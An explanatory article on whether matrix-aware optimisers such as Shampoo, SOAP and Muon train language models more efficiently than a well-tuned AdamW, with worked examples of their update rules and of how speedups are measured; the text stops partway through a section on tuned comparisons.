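# Are better optimisers still making language model training much more efficient?

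## What does an optimiser do, and what counts as an efficiency gain?

An optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to change a model's weights at each step of training. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a batch of text, the training program measures the errors and works out how each weight contributed to them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights. Better adjustments can bring a model to the same quality with less text, computation or time.

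AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, has long been the usual choice. Newer methods such as Muon treat each weight matrix as a whole. Developers have already used Muon on models with a trillion parameters (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). How much faster such methods are depends heavily on what "faster" means and how carefully researchers set up the comparison.

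### From loss to step

The goal of training is to reduce the loss. For a language model, this is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, state it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At a loss of 3 nats, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 5%. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly.

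The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, moves every weight against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. Batch size is the number of tokens the program processes before each step. Since a batch is only a sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all text. Momentum reduces this noise by using a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which keeps weights from growing without limit. Learning-rate decay lowers the learning rate during the run, often along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so that steps are large enough to make fast progress early and small enough to let the loss settle at the end. Engineers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts.

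Learning-rate decay makes it harder to compare training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss of a shorter run whose own schedule ends at that point, because the long run's learning rate has not yet come down. A fair comparison therefore needs runs that have completed their schedules.

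### The AdamW update

Plain gradient descent has a single learning rate for all weights. Where the loss is steep a long step overshoots, and where it is nearly flat a short step achieves almost nothing, so the steepest direction holds back all the others. A preconditioner is a transformation of the gradient that evens out such differences before the step. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a cheap one, and Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, changed its weight decay to produce AdamW. For a single weight w with gradient gₜ at step t, the update is:

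mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ [ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λwₜ₋₁ ]

The average m is the momentum term. With Kingma and Ba's default of β₁ = 0.9, it covers roughly the last ten gradients. The average v tracks squared gradients over a longer stretch, about a thousand steps at β₂ = 0.999. Both start at zero, so they are too small early on, which the third line corrects. At the first step, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g², and dividing by 1 − 0.9 and 1 − 0.999 restores g and g².

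In the last line, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and the fraction divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. The fraction is 1 whether the gradient is steadily 1 or steadily 0.001, so the weight moves by about η in either case. If the gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1, the average is near zero while √v̂ stays near 1, and the weight hardly moves. Kingma and Ba stress that, as a result, η roughly caps the length of any step, and multiplying all gradients by a constant changes nothing. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The formula treats each weight's gradient separately, but *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradients within a weight matrix are correlated. Matrix-aware optimisers try to exploit these correlations.

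The term λw is the weight decay. Common software for Adam used to add the decay to the gradient, so the division by √v̂ weakened it for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter moved it outside the fraction, so all weights now shrink at the same rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.01% of a weight. The form above multiplies the decay by the full learning rate, as does *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Loshchilov and Hutter multiplied it only by the schedule, not by the peak learning rate, so the same λ can shrink weights by very different amounts in two papers.

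### Four measures of speedup

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, propose comparing optimisers by fixing a target in advance and measuring what each run needs to reach it. Comparing loss curves by eye does not settle which optimiser is faster, because the curves can cross several times, as in an example they show, and the winner then depends on where one stops. The speedup is the amount of a resource that the baseline needs to reach the target, divided by the amount that the new optimiser needs. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, call this ratio a compute multiplier when the resource is computation, and describe a multiplier of 1.4 as a 40% saving. That multiplier means the baseline needs 40% more computation than the new run, which is a saving of 29%,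 so a percentage quoted alone can be ambiguous.

The resource can be any of four things:

- Tokens, the amount of text that the run consumes.
- Serial steps, the updates that have to happen one after another. Steps times batch size gives tokens.
- Arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six per parameter for every token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. The optimiser's own arithmetic comes on top.
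- Wall-clock time, which is steps times seconds per step, and so depends on the hardware and the code as well.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Three runs train the same one-billion-parameter model to the same loss, but Run C uses four times as many chips as the other two.

| | Run A: AdamW | Run B: new optimiser | Run C: AdamW, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 2 million |
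| Tokens | 20 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Serial steps | 40,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Operations | 1.20 × 10²⁰ | 1.01 × 10²⁰ | 1.92 × 10²⁰ |
| Seconds per step | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Wall-clock time | 11.1 hours | 11.6 hours | 4.4 hours |

Run B has a speedup over run A of 1.25 in tokens and steps, and of 1.19 in operations because its optimiser adds 5% to the arithmetic. Its speedup in time is 0.96, so it finishes later than run A. Run C has the same optimiser as run A and finishes 2.5 times faster, but it uses 60% more text and computation.

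Run B's steps may be slow because its optimiser needs whole matrices, which can force the chips to exchange pieces before updating the weights, as Khona and colleagues describe. AdamW handles each number separately, so every chip can update whatever share of the weights it holds. Better code could hide the delay and make run B the faster run without changing its mathematics. Someone paying for computing time cares about elapsed time, whereas a researcher judging an idea may prefer to count steps. The public benchmark AlgoPerf ranks training algorithms by wall-clock time on fixed hardware. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) calculates a second score from step counts to separate the quality of the steps from the time each one takes.

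### Run length and batch size

A comparison also has to fix how long the runs are. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how best to divide a given number of operations between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted the final loss with

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. If 6ND operations are all there is, a larger N means a proportionally smaller D, and the loss is lowest where αA/Nᵅ equals βB/Dᵝ. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. The best ratio D/N is then about (B/A) to the power 1/α, whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values that yield the familiar figure: with α at 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built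 to test their prediction, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter.

The Chinchilla ratio expresses a run's tokens as a multiple of that amount. A billion-parameter model reads 20 billion tokens at 1× and 160 billion at 8×. Developers often deliberately go far past 1×, because a small model trained for a long time takes little compute to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. An optimiser's advantage at 1× may therefore be a poor guide to its advantage in the runs that matter commercially. Researchers also count parameters differently. Wen and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that translate tokens into numbers, while Ferbach and colleagues include them. One of Ferbach and colleagues' small models has 186 million total parameters and 96 million without embeddings, so 1× means 3.7 billion tokens if embeddings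 are counted and 1.9 billion if they aren't.

Batch size involves a trade-off that McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put into a formula. When batches are small, each gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. When batches are very large, any two of them give almost the same gradient, and doubling the batch mostly wastes computation. For a batch of b tokens their formula amounts to

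tokens needed = Tₘᵢₙ(1 + b/b\*) and steps needed = Sₘᵢₙ(1 + b\*/b)

where Tₘᵢₙ and Sₘᵢₙ are the fewest tokens and the fewest steps that could reach the target, and b\* = Tₘᵢₙ/Sₘᵢₙ is the critical batch size. Runs A and C obey this formula with Tₘᵢₙ at 16 billion, Sₘᵢₙ at 8,000 and b\* at 2 million. Run C sits exactly at the critical batch size and needs twice the minimum of both. A batch of 8 million would cut the steps further, from 16,000 to 10,000, at a price of 80 billion tokens.

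Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, set the critical batch size lower, at the largest batch that needs no more than 20% more steps than perfect scaling would give. By that definition, the invented model's critical batch size would be about 0.4 million tokens instead of 2 million, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The critical batch size also changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that it starts near zero, rises rapidly and then levels off. Zhang and colleagues found that it grows with the amount of training text but hardly at all with the size of the model.

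It may also differ between optimisers. An optimiser that copes better with large batches lets a developer add chips and finish sooner, but this advantage would not show up in a test at one small batch size. For this reason, Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, argues that comparing optimisers on a fixed set of chips is not enough, and plots training time against the number of chips instead.

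### What a small difference in loss is worth

Experiments often give every optimiser the same number of tokens and compare the final losses. The differences look negligible, a few hundredths of a nat. To judge them one has to convert loss into computation, and the conversion is steep. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05 when developers divide the compute well between model and text. Turned round, the compute needed for a given loss varies as the loss to the power −20:

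C₂/C₁ = (L₁/L₂)²⁰

A 2% lower loss is then equivalent to using (1/0.98)²⁰, or about 1.5, times the compute. Qiu and colleagues give about 40% more compute for the same case because they use a linear approximation, 2% divided by 0.05. At a loss of 3, an improvement of 0.01 is equivalent to about 7% more compute. A compute speedup of 1.1 times corresponds to a loss only 0.014 lower, a speedup of 1.4 times to one 0.05 lower, and a speedup of 2 times to one 0.10 lower.

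The rule is rough. Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, it does not include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and each reduction of 0.01 takes more compute as the loss nears a floor. Suppose the floor is 1.8 and the part of the loss above it falls as compute to the power −0.15. Reducing the loss by 0.01 then takes about 6% more compute at a loss of 3 and about 18% more at a loss of 2.2. The rule also assumes that extra compute goes into a larger model as well as more text, so its compute figures do not convert directly into tokens for a model of fixed size.

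Even so, it shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. Suppose a new optimiser is no better than AdamW, and both would reach a loss of 3.00 with ideal settings. If a slightly poor learning rate leaves AdamW at 3.03, the new optimiser appears 1.22 times as efficient in compute. The same mistake in tuning the new optimiser would hide a true speedup of 1.2. Qiu and colleagues suspect that differences in hyperparameters are the main reason published comparisons disagree, and Dahl and colleagues treat the tuning procedure as part of the algorithm under test.

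A claimed speedup of 1.2 or 1.4 times may therefore reflect a better optimiser, a poorly tuned baseline or a favourable choice of which resource to measure. The question is whether the gains from better optimisers are large, whether they remain when both optimisers are tuned equally and all the resources they use are counted, and whether new gains are still being found.

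## How do Shampoo, SOAP and Muon differ from Adam?

Unlike Adam, which scales each number separately, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon even out the directions in which a weight matrix acts. Four numbers are enough to show the difference. Take a weight matrix with two rows and two columns, and suppose its gradient is

G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

where each inner bracket is a row.

### Singular values

A matrix turns one vector into another, usually changing its length and direction. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions whose outputs are also perpendicular. The factors by which the matrix stretches these inputs are its singular values. G turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero.

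In symbols, G = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. The formula splits G into one piece per direction:

G = 3 × [[½, ½], [½, ½]] + 1 × [[½, −½], [−½, ½]]

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of G, so it moves the weights three times as far along the strong direction, (1, 1), as along the weak direction, (1, −1).

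Adam, by contrast, has only one gradient to average on its first step, so it divides each entry by its own size, which leaves +1 or −1. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, point out that Adam without its running averages takes the sign of each entry in this way at every step. For G the result is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], whose singular values are 2 and 0. This step has rank one and does not move the weights along the weak direction, even though the loss slopes there too.

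Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates. The matrix [[3, 0], [0, 1]] has the same singular values as G, but its singular directions line up with its rows and columns. Adam's first step for it is the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which moves the weights equally far along both directions. Adam balances the directions only when they line up this way, and there is no reason to expect that in a trained network.

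### Shampoo

A preconditioner that handled every correlation would need to track how each entry of the gradient varies with each other entry. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that means about 280 trillion numbers. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, replaced this enormous table with two small ones, L for the rows and R for the columns:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + GₜGₜᵀ

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + GₜᵀGₜ

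Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η Lₜ^(−1/4) Gₜ Rₜ^(−1/4)

The diagonal of L adds up the squared length of each gradient row, and the other entries measure how far two rows point the same way. R does the same for columns. Both start as a tiny multiple of the identity. L and R are symmetric, so raising either to a power changes its stretch factors (eigenvalues) but not its directions (eigenvectors). Later versions replace the sums with running averages, so that old gradients fade.

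If G is the only gradient so far and we ignore the tiny starting value, L and R both equal [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. This matrix stretches the strong direction by 9 and the weak direction by 1, the squares of G's singular values. Raising it to the power −1/4 changes these factors to about 0.58 and 1. Shampoo multiplies G by the resulting matrix on the left and on the right, so the singular values of the step are 3 × 0.58 × 0.58 = 1 and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The step is the identity matrix, so it moves equally far in both directions.

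The same thing happens for any matrix. If L and R contain only the current gradient, as Bernstein and Newhouse show, Shampoo's step is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = U Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) Vᵀ = UVᵀ

UVᵀ, the polar factor of G, keeps G's singular vectors and sets every non-zero singular value to one. Computing it is called orthogonalisation.

Gupta and colleagues derived the power −1/4 from an analysis of convex problems, which have a single valley. L and R grow in proportion to the number of steps, so applying this power to both shrinks the steps as one over the square root of time, a common rate in such analyses. Engineers later found that −1/2 works better. That exponent suits tables that average many different gradients, but it overcorrects when L and R are built from G alone, giving singular values of 1/3 and 1.

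### SOAP

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, found that an idealised Shampoo with the power −1/2 is the same as running Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, in rotated coordinates. The axes of these coordinates are the eigenvectors of L and R, the "eigenbasis" of the preconditioner. Their own method runs Adam there instead. For each weight matrix, a step goes as follows:

1. Rotate the gradient into the new coordinates: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R, where the columns of Q_L and Q_R are the eigenvectors of L and R.
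2. Update the momentum M as Adam does, and rotate it too: M′ = Q_Lᵀ M Q_R.
3. Update V, the running average of the squared entries of G′.
4. Divide entry by entry: N′ = M′ / √(V + ε).
5. Rotate back and take the step: N = Q_L N′ Q_Rᵀ, then W ← W − ηN, with bias correction and weight decay as in AdamW.
6. Update the running averages L and R. Every few steps, recompute Q_L and Q_R.

In the example, the new axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). In these coordinates G becomes [[3, 0], [0, 1]], the case that Adam handles well. Adam's first step there is the identity, which stays the same when rotated back. If Q_L and Q_R are both the identity, SOAP is the same as Adam. To save memory, Vyas and colleagues leave the coordinates unrotated on very long sides of a matrix, such as the side of the embedding table with one entry per vocabulary item.

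Finding eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so Shampoo and SOAP recompute them only occasionally, every ten steps in the main experiments of Vyas and colleagues. Between updates, Shampoo's scaling barely changes, while SOAP's V changes at every step, so SOAP loses less quality when the eigenvectors are updated less often. The interval between updates is SOAP's only hyperparameter beyond those of AdamW. However, Khona and colleagues traced sudden jumps in the loss at very large batch sizes to outdated eigenvectors, and removed the jumps by updating the eigenvectors at every step and estimating L and R differently.

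These methods attempt to *whiten* the gradient, which means transforming it so that its entries are uncorrelated and equal in typical size. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) treats Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as three approximations to whitening. Adam rescales the entries as though they were already uncorrelated. Shampoo builds its transformation from row and column correlations, and SOAP uses those correlations to choose the coordinates in which it rescales.

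### Muon

Keller Jordan and six colleagues introduced Muon in a 2024 blog post. It does without L, R and V and stores nothing but momentum. The documentation of PyTorch's *Muon*, the version in a widely used machine-learning library, gives the whole algorithm for a weight matrix W:

1. Add the new gradient to the momentum: Bₜ = μBₜ₋₁ + Gₜ, with μ = 0.95.
2. Give the newest gradient extra weight, a variant known as Nesterov momentum: B̃ₜ = Gₜ + μBₜ.
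3. Approximate the polar factor of B̃ₜ with five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, and call the result Oₜ.
4. Apply weight decay: W ← W − ηλW.
5. Take the step: W ← W − ηsOₜ, where the factor s depends on the shape of the matrix.

On the first step, B̃ is 1.95 times G. Multiplying a matrix by a positive constant does not change its polar factor, so with exact arithmetic Oₜ is the identity, the same result as Shampoo without averaging.

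**The Newton–Schulz iteration.** Computing U, Σ and V at every step would be far too slow. Bernstein and Newhouse proposed a cheaper route, an iteration that mathematicians had known since the 1970s. Divide the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeat

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

The product XXᵀX has the same directions as X but cubes its singular values, so replacing X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX changes each singular value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³. Repeating this pushes every value between 0 and √3 towards 1. G's singular values start at 0.95 and 0.32 after the division. The larger one reaches 1.00 within two rounds, and the smaller one rises to 0.46, 0.64, 0.83, 0.96 and then 0.997 over five. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

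Muon uses a more aggressive polynomial:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.775XXᵀX + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Muon's polynomial multiplies very small singular values by about 3.4 in each round, compared with 1.5 for the cubic. After five rounds, a singular value of 0.01 reaches 0.70, whereas the cubic only brings it to 0.08. However, the values never settle at exactly 1. The singular values of G end at 0.75 and 1.13, so Muon's step is roughly [[0.94, −0.19], [−0.19, 0.94]], which is close to the identity.

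**The scaling factor.** The entries of a polar factor with A rows and B columns are typically about one over the square root of the larger dimension. Without a correction, the weights in large matrices would barely change. PyTorch offers three corrections, shown here with the factors they produce for a tall matrix (more rows than columns) and a wide one.

| Rule | Factor s | 16,384 rows, 4,096 columns | 4,096 rows, 16,384 columns |
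|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's original | √max(1, A/B) | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI's | 0.2 √max(A, B) | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Bernstein's | √(A/B) | 2 | 0.5 |

The rule from Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, gives entries a typical size of 0.2 to match AdamW's steps. According to PyTorch, Muon can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. For the tall matrix in the table, the same learning rate produces steps about 13 times as large under Moonshot's rule as under Jordan's, so learning rates from different Muon experiments are not directly comparable. None of the rules makes the rows of a tall matrix equal in length, a problem that later variants address.

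**Muon leaves some parameters to AdamW.** It handles only the matrices inside the network. In *Muon optimizer*, the method's public code, Jordan leaves the embeddings, the output layer and all scalars and vectors to AdamW. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that the size of a change to an embedding table should be measured differently, because the table receives the identity of one token and looks up one row, whereas an ordinary layer receives dense vectors. Every comparison of "Muon" with AdamW therefore compares a mixture of the two optimisers with AdamW alone.

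### What Muon gives up by not averaging squared gradients

Muon and Shampoo produce the same update from a single gradient, but their updates differ once gradients vary. Suppose the gradient alternates between G and [[1, 2], [2, 1]] from batch to batch. The gradient in the strong direction is then always 3, while the gradient in the weak direction alternates between +1 and −1 and so is only noise.

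After many steps with μ = 0.95, averaging leaves the strong component at 3 and shrinks the weak one to about 0.03. SOAP with the same momentum divides each component by its typical size, 3 and 1, so it takes a step of 1 along the strong direction and 0.03 along the weak one. An exact polar factor sets both to 1. Because Muon does not track the sizes of individual gradients, it would take full-sized steps back and forth in a direction where there is nothing to learn.

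SOAP uses more memory than Adam or Muon. The numbers that an optimiser stores typically take up more room than the model's weights, as Khona and colleagues note. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, *Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts mn stored numbers for Muon, 2mn for Adam and 6mn for SOAP. The SOAP figure holds for square matrices. SOAP keeps M and V, which are each the size of the weight matrix, as well as L, R and their eigenvectors, whose sizes depend on the squares of m and n. It therefore stores more than 6mn numbers for a long, narrow matrix.

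| Optimiser | Numbers stored | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | mn | 17 million | 67 million |
| AdamW | 2mn | 34 million | 134 million |
| Shampoo (2018 form, no momentum) | m² + n² | 34 million | 285 million |
| SOAP | 2mn + 2m² + 2n² | 101 million | 705 million |

A whole model saves somewhat less with Muon than the table suggests, since AdamW still looks after the embeddings and the output layer.

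### Steepest descent under the spectral norm

Bernstein and Newhouse also offer a reason to want the polar factor in the first place. Suppose a step may have only a limited size, and the aim is to get the largest fall in loss that the gradient predicts. The best step then depends on how one measures size. Formally, steepest descent chooses the change ΔW that minimises

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2) ‖ΔW‖²

The first term multiplies matching entries of G and ΔW and adds them up, which gives the predicted change in loss. The second penalises large steps, where λ is the fixed strength of the penalty and ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the step under the chosen norm, or measure of size.

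The table gives the predicted fall in loss for the example when each kind of step has size one under three different norms.

| Step | Size = largest singular value | Size = largest entry | Size = root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 3.33 | 5 | **3.16** |
| Signs (Adam without averages) | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| Polar factor (Muon without momentum) | **4** | 4 | 2.83 |

Each method takes the steepest descent step under a particular norm. For Muon without momentum, this is the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

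The case for this norm is that the spectral norm of a weight change limits how much the layer's output can change for any input of a given length. Bernstein and Newhouse prove a corresponding bound on the loss for the simplest case, a single linear layer with squared error. The update that minimises this bound is the polar factor multiplied by a step length proportional to the sum of the gradient's singular values. Muon replaces that step length with a preset learning rate. Extending the argument to full networks takes more advanced mathematics.

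As a result, researchers describe the same algorithm in conflicting terms. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* calls Muon the simplest second-order optimiser, which means that it uses curvature, or how quickly the slope changes along a direction. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that methods like it are first-order, because their norm is fixed in advance and they don't measure curvature. The norm view also has practical uses. Slides published by ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research network, describe using it to set Muon's step length automatically, after a colleague complained in 2024 that the method was "so hard to tune".

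### Does the loss landscape explain Muon's advantage?

A good step under a plausible norm does not necessarily train a model quickly, because the fall in loss depends on curvature as well as slope, and the spectral norm contains no information about curvature. A 2025 analysis by Weijie Su found that orthogonalisation is optimal if the curvature is the same in every direction. Wu and colleagues cite this analysis and set out to test whether that condition holds.

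They saved copies of a 64-million-parameter model while training it with Muon, and split the momentum of its 72 weight matrices into singular directions, 512 per matrix. They ranked each matrix's directions from strongest to weakest. For each of 32 positions in this ranking, they moved all 72 matrices together along their directions at that position and estimated the step length that would lower the loss most. This length is close to the slope divided by the curvature. They measured both on batches not used to compute the gradient, because weak directions look more useful than they are on the original batch.

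The curvature was far from uniform. The best step along the strongest direction, which carried most of the momentum, was short. The best step along the next direction was about five times as long, and for nearly all the rest it was still several times as long. This gap was small at the start of training, widened within a few hundred training steps and then persisted. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a run with AdamW and in a 124-million-parameter model.

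On this account, optimisers differ in how they divide movement between directions. In the example, the ratio of movement in the strong direction to movement in the weak one is 3 to 1 for gradient descent and 1 to 1 for Muon. On a landscape like the measured one, a ratio of about 1 to 5 would work better. G is an unlucky case for Adam, which ignores the weak direction entirely on its first step. In the real model, Adam gave the weaker directions about ten times the relative weight that gradient descent did, though the strongest still dominated.

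Some evidence beyond the measurement itself supports this account. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Muon that takes longer steps in all but the strongest directions. It needed fewer tokens than Muon in every comparison they ran, with models of up to a billion parameters. They also cite separate work in which removing the weakest directions from Muon's update made the optimiser markedly worse. The total possible gain is less certain, because their estimate of the ideal step assumes that movements along different directions do not affect one another.

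Muon and Adam also produce different models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) measured the effective rank of the models' internal features, roughly the number of directions over which the features spread. In GPT-2, a small language model, the effective rank averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In an image model, the figures were 6.9 and 1.9. This fits the idea that Muon makes more use of weak directions, but it does not show that spreading features over more directions makes training faster.

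### Kaon: random singular values

*Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) challenges the geometric explanation more directly. Its optimiser, Kaon, keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but replaces the singular values with effectively random numbers. Kaon uses an iteration much like Newton–Schulz, but with a chaotic polynomial. It repeatedly replaces each singular value x with 4.1x(1 − x²)², which makes the final value unpredictable. No choice of norm would lead to such a step, yet Kaon closely matched Muon's final loss on a text set of 118 million tokens and in NanoGPT, a popular set-up for training small language models.

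Replacing the gradient's singular values with random ones still gives a step that reduces the loss, to first order, as long as the new values are positive. For G, whose singular values are 3 and 1, random values of 0.4 and 0.9 give a predicted fall of 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.1, compared with 4 for the exact polar factor.

Two further experiments show where the singular values do matter. The first deleted only the largest singular values, which improved on plain gradient descent but fell short of Muon. The second tested Freon, a family of optimisers that replaces each singular value σ with σ^(1−2c), up to an overall scale. Setting c to 0 gives gradient descent, and setting it to 1/2 gives Muon. When c is above 1/2, the order reverses, so the directions with the smallest singular values get the longest steps. For example, at c = 2/3, G's singular values of 3 and 1 become 0.69 and 1. Nearly all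 settings above zero performed similarly provided they shrank the large singular values enough, and the best for GPT-2 was between 1/2 and 1. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that no steepest-descent method whose norm depends only on singular values can reverse their order, so the spectral norm cannot explain why settings above 1/2 work.

Kaon is weaker evidence against the account of Wu and colleagues. Its random values come from much the same distribution for strong and weak directions, so over many steps it moves the weights about equally far along each, as Muon does. The experiment shows that Muon does not need an accurate polar factor, which helps explain why the rough Newton–Schulz result of 0.75 and 1.13 is good enough. It does not show that every way of dividing movement among the directions would work, and the poor results of gradient descent suggest otherwise.

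Shumaylov and colleagues propose an explanation based on step length. The largest fall in loss that a single step can achieve, if its length is ideal, is about

½ × Φ × γ²

Here Φ is the squared slope of the batch's loss along the step, divided by the curvature. The alignment γ compares the slope of the loss over all the data with the slope for the batch, and is low when a step mostly fits noise in the batch. In GPT-2, moving away from the gradient's direction lowered γ but raised Φ by more than enough to compensate.

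They then studied a simplified regression problem in which they could calculate the ideal length of every step. With ideal lengths, plain gradient descent beat orthogonalised descent. But its ideal length jumped from one step to the next, whereas for orthogonalised descent it stayed almost constant. Developers fix the learning-rate schedule in advance, so only a method with a steady ideal length can come close to its best performance. This is an attractive explanation of why Muon works in practice, but the evidence comes mainly from the simplified problem. Shumaylov and colleagues report that the same model describes GPT-2 poorly, and it cannot explain the best Freon settings there.

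The accounts agree that plain gradient descent moves too far in the strongest directions, but they leave open whether Muon's equal steps are the best correction. Wu and colleagues would give weak directions longer steps than Muon does, and the best Freon settings support this. *Muonᵖ* (2026) argues that Muon overcorrects for some applications, and raises the singular values to a fractional power so that strong directions still get longer steps than weak ones. With a power of one half, G's singular values would become 1.73 and 1. Which correction works better may depend on how much of the gradient in the weak directions is noise, which Muon cannot determine from its single momentum matrix.

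## How large is the gain over a well-tuned AdamW?

With equal tuning, AdamW has needed 1.1 to 1.4 times as many tokens as matrix-aware optimisers in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Several papers had claimed a factor of two. The lower figures come from a comparison of eleven optimisers by Wen and colleagues, first posted in September 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

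### How Wen and colleagues tuned the optimisers

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimisers by training transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Run lengths ranged from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, and they scored each run by its final loss on a separate set of cleaned web pages.

| Group | Optimiser | Difference from AdamW |
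|---|---|---|
| Less noisy updates | NAdamW | Uses Nesterov momentum, as Muon does |
| | MARS | Corrects each gradient by its change since the last step |
| | Cautious | Skips weights whose update disagrees in sign with the gradient |
| Less memory | Lion | Keeps only momentum and takes its sign |
| | Adam-mini | Shares one average of squared gradients across a block of weights |
| Matrix-aware | Muon, SOAP | Described above |
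| | Scion | Muon, with sign updates for the embeddings and output layer |
| | Kron | Learns its row and column preconditioners by small corrections |
| Curvature estimate | Sophia | Divides by an estimate of each weight's curvature |

The tuning had three phases:

1. Starting from settings close to those its inventors recommended, they varied one hyperparameter of an optimiser at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They went round the list until nothing helped. AdamW's list had eight entries: learning rate, weight decay, warmup (the initial stretch in which the learning rate rises), batch size, β₁, β₂, ε and the limit on gradient size. They did this for six combinations of model size and run length.
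2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best value shifts with model size or run length, and retuned only those for six more combinations. AdamW has four of them (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size). Muon has one, the learning rate.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at 1× confirmed that the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

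In a 300-million-parameter AdamW run, doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch to about half a million tokens lowered it further to 3.263. Together the two changes lowered the loss by 0.035. Muon's lead over the tuned AdamW at that size was 0.039, so it would have been nearly twice as large without them.

Changing one setting at a time can still miss a better combination. For example, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate times λ, so a lower learning rate may help only if λ is raised too. This search would then reject each change when tested alone. Wen and colleagues' settings are good, but nobody has shown that they are the best for AdamW or the other optimisers.

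### What remained of the speedup

To turn losses into speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at each model size and read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW's four losses fit

L = 2.665 + 0.240 r^(−0.49)

almost exactly, where r is the Chinchilla ratio. Muon reached 2.748 at 8×. According to the curve, AdamW would get there at about 8.8×, which gives a token speedup of 1.10. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to Muon's other runs.

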